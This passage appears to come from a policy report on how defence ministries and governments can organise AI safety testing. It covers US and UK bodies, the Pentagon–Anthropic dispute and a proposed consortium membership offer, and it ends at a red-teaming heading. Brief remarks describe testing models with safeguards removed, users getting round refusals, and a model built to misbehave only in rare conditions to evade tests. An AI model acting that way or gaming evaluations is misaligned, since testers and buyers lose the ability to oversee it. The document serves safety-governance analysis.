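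In May 2026 NIST gave the consortium its present name and turned it towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI, including the promotion of American technology. Six task groups now do the work:

- **Testing standards.** Members write early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. Private standards organisations then take over the drafts.
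- **Risk annotation.** This group builds tools for NIST's programme on the risks and impacts of AI.
- **Evaluation methods.** Members identify gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- **BENGAL.** With IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, this group studies how language models mislead, leak sensitive information, reason badly and give way to attacks. Its goal is to make them usable for intelligence analysis.
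- **Documentation.** Members design standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security.** NIST restarted this group from the old consortium to compare ways of measuring dangerous abilities.

BENGAL is the closest match to the imagined assistant that ranks sightings for an analyst. No group deals specifically with targeting or autonomous weapons.

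Most of the six groups still work on measurement, and an armed force that wants to adopt AI also needs good measurements, so the change of purpose is smaller than it may seem. But it shows how much the members depend on the agency. A company that joined in 2024 to work on safety had to sign an amendment in 2026 accepting the new aims. The consortium's activities also lost momentum, and NIST expected them to resume "in earnest" only in August.

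NIST plans to keep secrets out of the main body. According to PolicyRisk, any national-security research would take place in separate groups with extra security rules and members whom NIST alone selects. NIST left the requirements for classified work to be set after the launch. Some separation is unavoidable at this size, because a shared list of unrepaired weaknesses would reach 840 readers if each of the 280 organisations named three people.

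Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is a smaller body with closer ties to the intelligence services. The government announced it in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million of public money and invited companies to add more. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. They study how attackers might exploit AI systems and how to defend them. Intelligence staff have belonged to the partnership from the start, so they can steer research towards threats they can't describe publicly. Like NIST's consortium, the laboratory produces knowledge but does not license products.

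### Testing one developer at a time

NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

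CAISI signs a separate voluntary agreement with each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's instructions. Its staff can evaluate a model before and after release and do joint research with the developer. By May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

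Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. A normal chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, so the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered correctly. This matters because a thief who stole the model, or a user who found a way round the refusal, could get any answer the model can give. A developer would be reckless to hand a version with weakened safeguards to a consortium that includes its competitors, which is a strong argument for testing one company at a time.

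To find enough specialists, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which draws on the rest of government and has no company members. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first participants in November 2024: the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop tests, assess risks together and run red-team exercises on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. A nuclear weapons laboratory can tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is dangerous, which neither a developer nor NIST could safely judge alone.

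CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But the May agreements support testing in classified environments, so CAISI staff can take part in classified work even if another agency leads it.

CAISI cannot block a release. A developer could also stop cooperating, and CAISI would then have to test the public version, with its refusals in place. CAISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and NIST lists assessments of several such models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The US government could therefore know more about a Chinese model than about an American one whose developer had withdrawn.

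A memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, does bring CAISI's results closer to a purchase. Under the memorandum, which is on the same NIST list, CAISI supports evaluation during federal procurement. The buyer still makes the decision, but a developer can now lose a sale because of a bad result.

Britain has chosen a similarly voluntary approach for its testing centre. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help work out good practice that might later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements.

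### The classified review before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a review of models' hacking abilities. Its full title is "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The procedure, as the law firm Taft describes it in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, works as follows:

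1. Government agencies write a classified set of tests for hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government to determine whether its model crosses that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", selected organisations that receive it early.
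4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA leads the group of agencies writing the tests. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it unmatched expertise and a conflict of interest.

The developer's participation is voluntary throughout, and the order expressly rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence. Suppose that on day 25 the testers find that a model can break into the software of a widely used military radio. They can tell the developer, warn the radio's owners and ask for a delay, but this part of the order doesn't let them require one, so the developer could go ahead on day 31.

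The time limit may matter as much as the lack of a veto. An earlier draft allowed 90 days rather than 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If testers needed two weeks to install a model on a secure network, the shorter limit would reduce their testing time from 76 days to 16. Agencies could recover some of the lost time by preparing the network in advance, but only if developers warn them that a model is coming.

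Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the agencies' deadline. The White House said it had met the deadline but did not publish the framework. In *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed to CBS News that it was complete but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

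The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train its model to do well on published questions and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the US most. These reasons do not apply to an unclassified description of the procedure. Without one, a smaller developer cannot tell what volunteering would involve, and outsiders cannot judge whether the government is applying the same terms to everyone. The review also covers only hacking, so a model that gives bad advice about targets could easily pass.

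### A one-page promise

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more prominent backers but less institutional structure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists these as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

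This is close to how large companies supervise their accounts. For a new model, the first layer might be a rule that the model cannot reach the internet during a hacking test. In the second, a separate team in the company would check the network logs for violations. Outside auditors would examine the rule and the logs, and independent directors would hear about any failure from someone other than the engineers who caused it. Each layer can catch mistakes that the previous one missed, provided the people involved do not all rely on one engineer's summary.

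Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. It does mention possible future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. The chemical and nuclear cases suggest that this threat may influence the companies more than their promises do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

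Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop models and run much of the world's cloud computing, are not among the six signatories, and neither is Palantir or any arms manufacturer. This matters for defence because a system such as Maven could contain a signatory's model even though the company that assembled the system had not signed. Microsoft has signed other pledges. In December it joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in backing the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A developer can sign all of these pledges without giving inspectors any access.

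The follow-up so far has been political. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, as ABC News reported in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It also handles dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names Jay Clayton, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as its head. The task force has four members, which is enough people to question six companies but not to audit them.

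### Bodies that industry runs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, as a non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members fund it through dues. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. A group this small can pass on a warning the same day. But the Forum has no government members and issues no licences, so it cannot compare members' findings with secret intelligence or keep a product off the market.

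Three of its founders want a stronger body. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which draws largely on reporting by The Information. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, and as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have done so.

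Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Members' fees fund it, and it can fine a firm, suspend it or bar an individual from the trade. These penalties are effective because federal law requires almost any firm that trades shares for the public to belong, so a broker who resigns has to close the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its punishments.

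The AI version would apparently have none of this support. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough backing within the administration. They then planned a body without federal oversight and have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Without a law, an expelled developer would lose its membership but could keep selling. The result might look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care than FINRA.

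A defence ministry could supply part of what is missing by buying frontier models only from members in good standing. An expelled developer would then lose its military contracts. The ministry would want a say in the rules, or at least observers on the committee that writes them, because otherwise three suppliers would be deciding who else may compete for its contracts.

### Consortia that buy prototypes

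The Pentagon already buys technology through consortia, using "other transaction" agreements. These contracts, which Congress allows for research and prototypes, are exempt from most federal procurement rules. The Pentagon signs one agreement with the firm that manages the consortium. Officials then describe a problem to the members, who may number in the hundreds. Interested members submit short proposals, the officials choose one, and the managing firm passes on the money. Members usually pay modest dues, and the Pentagon pays for the projects.

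These are bidding pools, and their members have no duty to share safety work. But unlike every body described so far, they let the Pentagon order full production of a successful prototype from its maker without a second competition, provided it chose that maker through competition in the first place. The agreement can define success. For the sighting assistant, success could mean ranking nine in ten real launchers in the top twenty, resisting a list of planted reports and passing an outside red-team test. A developer that failed would lose the easy route to a production contract, which is usually worth far more than the prototype.

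The same legal form works with a single company. The Pentagon used a prototype agreement for its $200 million deal with OpenAI in 2025. But the main attraction of these agreements is speed, and officials who choose them to avoid delays may not want to require a demanding test.

### Government or industry in charge

The case for putting government in charge is strongest where testing requires secret information. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), by Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, argues that the US government should lead in assessing the worst things hostile actors could do with frontier AI, in a security partnership with developers and allied countries. A company does not know which of its model's abilities would help a particular foreign weapons programme, and it has no commercial reason to find out. Officials also answer to elected politicians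 rather than to the members of an industry body.

The objection to a government tester is that governments have other aims, and those aims change. CAISI has had three names in about three years. Besides testing models for danger, its current duties include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. An agency would need unusual independence to publish a damaging result about an American model while trying to persuade other countries to adopt that model. In military work, the government is also the customer. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, a developer might reasonably worry that a government tester would treat a model's refusal to fire as a defect.

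Industry can offer better knowledge of the models, and it can pay salaries that attract people with that knowledge. The nuclear institute used both advantages effectively. An industry body can also work across borders and survive a change of president. Its members may admit mistakes more readily to engineers from another company than to an official who could punish them.

It is much less certain that the Standards Authority would discipline a powerful member. The three companies planning it are among those it would have to judge, and each could leave. Stan reports that Bill Gates is among the critics who say self-regulation is not enough for AI. Competition law adds a difficulty. If rival developers agree to hold back any model that fails a test, a court could treat the agreement as a safety measure or as a pact to restrict supply. US law gives joint research ventures and standards organisations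 some protection from damages if they notify the authorities, but it does not fully exempt them from competition law. Such agreements would be easier to defend if a government took part in the body or requested the standard.

The objection to industry control seems the more serious one for defence-relevant AI. An industry body on its own cannot get access to secrets or refuse to buy a system, however sincere its members are, whereas a government body can do both even if its aims are mixed. Government control does not require government staff in every role. Officials could decide what a system must withstand and whether to buy it, while specialists on loan from several developers help to design the tests, as long as nobody judges their own employer's product.

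### Matching the form to the job

| Body | Who takes part | What they sign | Who pays | Classified material | Power to refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Over 280 organisations at its founding, including arms makers | Research agreement with NIST | NIST and members, mostly in kind | Only in possible separate groups | None |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | British agencies, universities, companies | Research partnership | Mainly government at first | Intelligence agencies take part | None |
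| CAISI testing | CAISI and one developer at a time | Separate voluntary agreement | Government pays its testers, developer provides access | Possible under the May 2026 agreements | None |
| EO 14409 review | NSA-led agencies and willing developers | Voluntary framework, unpublished | Government pays for its tests | Yes, tests and thresholds | None; the order rules out licensing |
| White House Accord | Six companies | One-page pledge | Presumably each company | Not its purpose | None |
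| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers | Membership and information-sharing agreement | Members | No government channel | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not settled | Probably members | Not settled | Not settled |
| Pentagon prototype consortium | Companies and universities seeking contracts | "Other transaction" agreement | Pentagon, plus members' dues | Possible for cleared members | Yes, over its own purchases |

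A large research consortium should write common tests and documentation, because those improve when many people criticise them. It should not discuss unrepaired weaknesses. For that, a ministry needs a small group of developers with cleared staff and a written duty to warn each other. Testing an unreleased model without its safeguards requires a one-to-one agreement, and testing it against secret attack methods requires a classified review. A pledge is useful mainly as a first step, when developers will not yet accept anything firmer.

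The buyer is responsible for keeping an unsafe system out of military service. For the sighting assistant, the ministry could use test methods from a research consortium, ask CAISI or its equivalent to examine the underlying model, and have a small cleared body attack the complete product. The purchase contract would make payment for full production depend on the results. A founder with limited time should write that clause first, because it gives developers a reason to cooperate with everything else. The clause will not help with a civilian model that can break into military networks but no ministry wants to buy. None of the bodies in the table can stop such a model's release, and a government that wants that power will have to ask its legislature for it.

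## Bringing developers in

A clause that ties payment to test results works only on developers that want the ministry's money. Other developers may join to get a security clearance, shared test sites or protection from lawsuits. Each of these places some burden on the government, and none attracts every developer a consortium needs.

### Purchasing power

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Albon reported that the four would develop AI agents for national security work, though the Pentagon did not name the missions. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and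 Oracle. Anthropic is not among them because of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its model.

Contracts of this size matter less to a frontier developer than they may seem. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year. The company feared losing "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 if federal agencies and defence contractors all stopped dealing with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Private customers also watch what the government does, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries after the government turned against it.

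Using this power takes time and limits a ministry's choice of products. Its officials must be willing to turn down the best product on offer, and they need a second supplier. They will have the most influence over firms that depend on defence contracts, and little over a developer that gives its model away or whose civilian business is so large that it can ignore the ministry's offer.

### The dispute with Anthropic

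US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them, and by January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. The two remaining prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

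In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible, so some legal uses could still do harm. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

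The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to an elected president decide how to fight, and that a supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them. The think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, calls this "a private veto over lawful operations".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also feared that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in a later version. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question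 raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

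The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, even outside defence. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That day, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

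The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system or maliciously subvert it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's remaining reason was its distrust of the company, which its own memorandum linked to Anthropic's statements in the press. Lin concluded that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

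The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon and against Anthropic on 25 September. It applied a 2018 supply-chain security law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a good motive makes no difference under this law. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions, so the risk remains even if nobody can alter an installed copy. The majority also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deception and that a restriction written openly into a contract is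 not deceptive.

The rulings can both stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagree about whether officials were punishing Anthropic for what it said.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remained in force going into December 2026. It blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains. Lin's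 ruling lifted the much wider ban on doing any business with the company.

By then the Pentagon had largely switched away from Anthropic. In March it had given its staff 180 days, until early September, to remove the company's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still under way. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report that removal took longer than planned because so many systems contained Claude. According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Palantir supplies one of the main systems that used Claude, so Sankar had a reason to make the change sound easy.

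### When a buyer punishes a safety limit

In the earlier example of two bidders, the buyer made testing profitable by refusing bids from developers that skipped it. A buyer can also make a safety restriction unprofitable by refusing bids from developers that insist on it. Anthropic kept two restrictions and lost its defence business, while eight other companies signed agreements for lawful use on classified networks. Any developer considering a similar restriction now knows that it could lose business too. The penalty Anthropic feared was also many times larger than the contract. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the appeals court's ruling has left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

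A safety body should worry even more about how the Pentagon treated the question about the Maduro operation. Developers need to ask how their models behaved in use so they can fix what went wrong. If officials treat such questions as signs of disloyalty, developers will stop asking them.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about the restrictions themselves. A commander cannot wait for a supplier to respond during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do. Both Anthropic and Lin accepted that a ministry is entitled to prefer a supplier that sets no conditions. The sanctions went well beyond that preference by also restricting whom other companies could deal with.

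Shared testing could have dealt with part of the problem. Michael feared that Anthropic would slip changes into a later version. But the Pentagon and cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's file contained no explanation of why such tests would miss a harmful change. A consortium could run the same tests on each supplier's new and previous versions and investigate any differences. A determined saboteur could still evade the tests by making a model misbehave only in rare circumstances. But the tests would cover all suppliers, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

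Founders should also keep a developer's membership of the safety body separate from its success as a supplier. A ministry could then reject a product because of its restrictions without cutting the developer off from safety warnings. This would protect the developer's membership but not its sales, because no membership agreement can take away a minister's legal powers.

Different parts of a government may also want different things from the same developer. In April 2026 White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, the government's AI testing centre (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A developer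 that joins a consortium should therefore find out which officials can speak for the buyer.

### Early access, test sites and clearances

A consortium could use the "trusted partner" status under Executive Order 14409 to attract members. A power company with early access to a model could use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers had the same tool. A defence contractor could start adapting its products sooner.

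The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has not published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A rejected company therefore can't tell what to improve, and officials could exclude a company that had criticised them and not have to explain why. The memo proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an applicant does, after consulting the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Such criteria might cover how many people depend on the applicant's systems, how quickly it can install patches, and who on its staff would use the model. A consortium could add completed safety tests to these criteria.

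Early access becomes riskier as more organisations receive it. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of leaking the model during early access, the risk of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 partners and 63% with 100. Early access also does little to attract the model's own developer, which already has the model. That developer's main benefit is a say in who the first users are.

Shared test sites appeal most to companies that cannot afford their own. DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator, already gives start-ups access to a network of test centres in allied countries. To test the imagined assistant that ranks sightings of missile launchers, a shared site could keep the two thousand old reports on a secure computer, run each developer's product on them and send back only the score, so that the reports never leave the building. The ministry would have to pay for the site and its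 cleared staff, and developers would have to trust those staff with their models.

An American company can get the security clearance it needs to work with classified information only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for particular work. A consortium's government members could act as sponsors. But the vetting is slow. Anthropic's took 18 months, in which time a start-up that spends $300,000 a month would use up $5.4 million. Companies under foreign ownership or control face further restrictions. Even a cleared company's position is not secure. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the Pentagon's security agency had cleared it for top-secret work.

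### Competition law, secrecy and liability

Competitors that work together risk an antitrust lawsuit, and in the US a plaintiff who wins one normally collects triple damages. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk for joint research and testing. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against any harm to competition before ruling it illegal. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, their liability can be limited to actual damages. For a venture that illegally cost its customers $50 million, damages would fall from $150 million to $50 million, plus interest and legal fees.

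Under the law, the government publishes a notice naming the members, so a defence consortium cannot keep its membership secret. The law also does not cover exchanges of information about prices and sales that the research does not require, or most agreements about what members may market, such as a pact to hold back any product that fails a test. For standards organisations, the lower damages protect only the organisation, not the companies taking part. The consortium can avoid most of these problems by limiting itself to testing and leaving all buying decisions to the ministry.

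Developers also want to know who will see their trade secrets. Under the law governing research agreements like the NIST AI Consortium's, a federal laboratory must not disclose trade secrets that a company brings to the work. The laboratory can also protect commercially valuable results of the joint research from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years, by which time most of today's models will be obsolete. These rules apply only to the government, so members need separate promises of confidentiality from each other.

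Members will also worry about what the buyer learns. If testers report every weakness to purchasing officials, developers will hide the ones they already know about, but if testers report nothing, the ministry will be paying for evidence it cannot use. One compromise would be to send the results of compulsory tests straight to the buyer, but give developers some time to repair weaknesses they report voluntarily. That delay should not apply to systems already in service, because their users need to know at once. A contract also cannot guarantee secrecy once a dispute reaches court. Lin's public ruling, for example, quotes the private emails between Amodei and Michael.

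The best-known American liability shield for security products is the SAFETY Act of 2002. If the Department of Homeland Security grants a company's request to designate its anti-terrorism technology, the company's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and courts cannot award punitive damages. A second level of approval, certification, gives the company a strong defence against any liability, unless it misled the department. AI that detects intruders in a power network might qualify.

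The SAFETY Act would not help the maker of a targeting system that caused a mistaken strike abroad, because the harm would not come from an act of terrorism. American suppliers of military equipment have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. It protects a manufacturer if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The duty to warn encourages openness, but precise specifications are harder to write for a frontier model, because nobody can specify how it will answer every question. A consortium's written standard might help, but a court might not accept it.

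Any limit on liability also weakens a developer's reason to be careful. In the example of two bidders, halving the companies' accident losses would raise the gain from skipping tests from $20 million to $25 million. A consortium that offers such protection should withdraw it from members that skip tests or hide what they know.

### What four kinds of developer stand to gain

**Frontier laboratories** have the models and engineers that everyone else needs, but depend least on defence money. Clearances and secret information about threats may attract them more than a contract would, because they cannot get either elsewhere. They also have to satisfy their own staff. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. A laboratory will find it easier to join if it can tell its employees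 exactly what the consortium may do with its models.

**Defence-technology firms** are much more sensitive to the buyer's demands. Anduril, an American maker of drones and autonomous weapons, and Helsing, a German maker of strike drones and battlefield software, sell almost entirely to governments. Palantir also has many civilian customers. These firms worry that competitors will learn how their products work, so they are likely to prefer a test site run by government staff. Common tests would help them when they have to replace one supplier's model with another's, as Palantir did with Claude. Helsing would have trouble joining classified work in an American body, so allied governments would need to accept each other's test results.

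**Small suppliers** have the most trouble with fixed costs. A $500,000 test would take 0.25% of a $200 million contract but a quarter of a $2 million one. They also suffer from other companies' disputes. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the order against Anthropic applies to every subcontractor on a Pentagon contract and can cover products in which Anthropic's software is only incidental. A ten-person firm that had built Claude into its drone software would have to find out whether it could still sell that software. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. Shared test sites and reusable results would help small suppliers more than anyone else, provided the consortium keeps its fees low. Legislation may not bring them in, because a Senate bill on reporting by AI contractors would cover only companies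 with deals of $100 million or more.

**Open-weight developers** are harder to reach, because a ministry can download their models without signing a contract. These developers also cannot recall the copies if a serious flaw appears. Purchasing power can still influence some of them. Nvidia and Reflection, which both favour open models, signed the May 2026 agreements. In July 2026, more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build support for continued access to open-source models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). The members would presumably welcome evidence that open models are safe to use, and oppose any body that could stop them publishing.

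A consortium could offer open-weight developers a free, confidential test before release, while they can still change the model. It could also invite the alliance as a single member, but each company would still have to agree to the tests. Chinese developers are very unlikely to join an American or NATO body, so the consortium would have to test their models after release.

### A model membership offer

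A defence ministry could start with the terms below, in which the figures are only suggestions. The terms would take effect once an agreed group of major developers had signed, so that none of them would be bound before the others.

Each member would have these duties:

- Submit every new version intended for military use to the agreed tests before delivery, with a list of what has changed.
- Tell the buyer, before signing a contract, which uses the developer forbids, which it has not tested, and why.
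- Settle any exceptions to those limits in advance, so that no commander has to call the company during an operation.
- Report serious weaknesses to the consortium.
- Pay annual dues of 0.5% of defence sales. A firm selling $2 million a year would pay $10,000, and one selling $200 million would pay $1 million.

In return, the government would offer:

- The right to bid for the ministry's AI contracts, which it would deny to developers that refuse the tests.
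- Use of the shared test site, with results that every branch of the armed forces accepts.
- Sponsorship for a security clearance when the work requires one.
- Early access to new models under published criteria, if the model's developer agrees.
- Sixty days to repair a weakness that a member reports voluntarily, before purchasing officials hear of it. This would not apply to systems already in service.
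- Legal help with the antitrust notice, and limits on liability that a member loses if it conceals a danger.
- A written explanation and 30 days to reply before any exclusion from the consortium. In an emergency the ministry could suspend a member at once, but the suspension would end after 30 days unless an independent panel confirmed it.
- A promise that no member will lose its seat for declaring a safety limit or asking how the armed forces used its product.

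The exit terms would be:

- A member can leave with six months' notice. It loses the right to bid on the day it leaves.
- It must support the systems it has already delivered for up to 12 months while the ministry finds a replacement.
- It must continue to protect other members' secrets and to warn users about dangers in its own products.
- The government must return or delete the member's models, except for copies still in service, and must keep its test records confidential.

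A ministry will find the promise to protect a member's seat the hardest to accept, and frontier laboratories have the most reason to insist on it. The terms for an orderly exit should be easier to agree on. Even at the height of their dispute, Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

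## Running joint red-team tests

A developer that promises to submit every new version for testing needs to know what the test involves. The ministry, the developer and the testers should settle most of the details before testing starts, including the military use, the adversary, who will do the testing, what they may see, the number of trials and the pass mark. If they wait until results come in, whoever most wants the product in service will push for the easier option.

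### Choosing the use and the adversary

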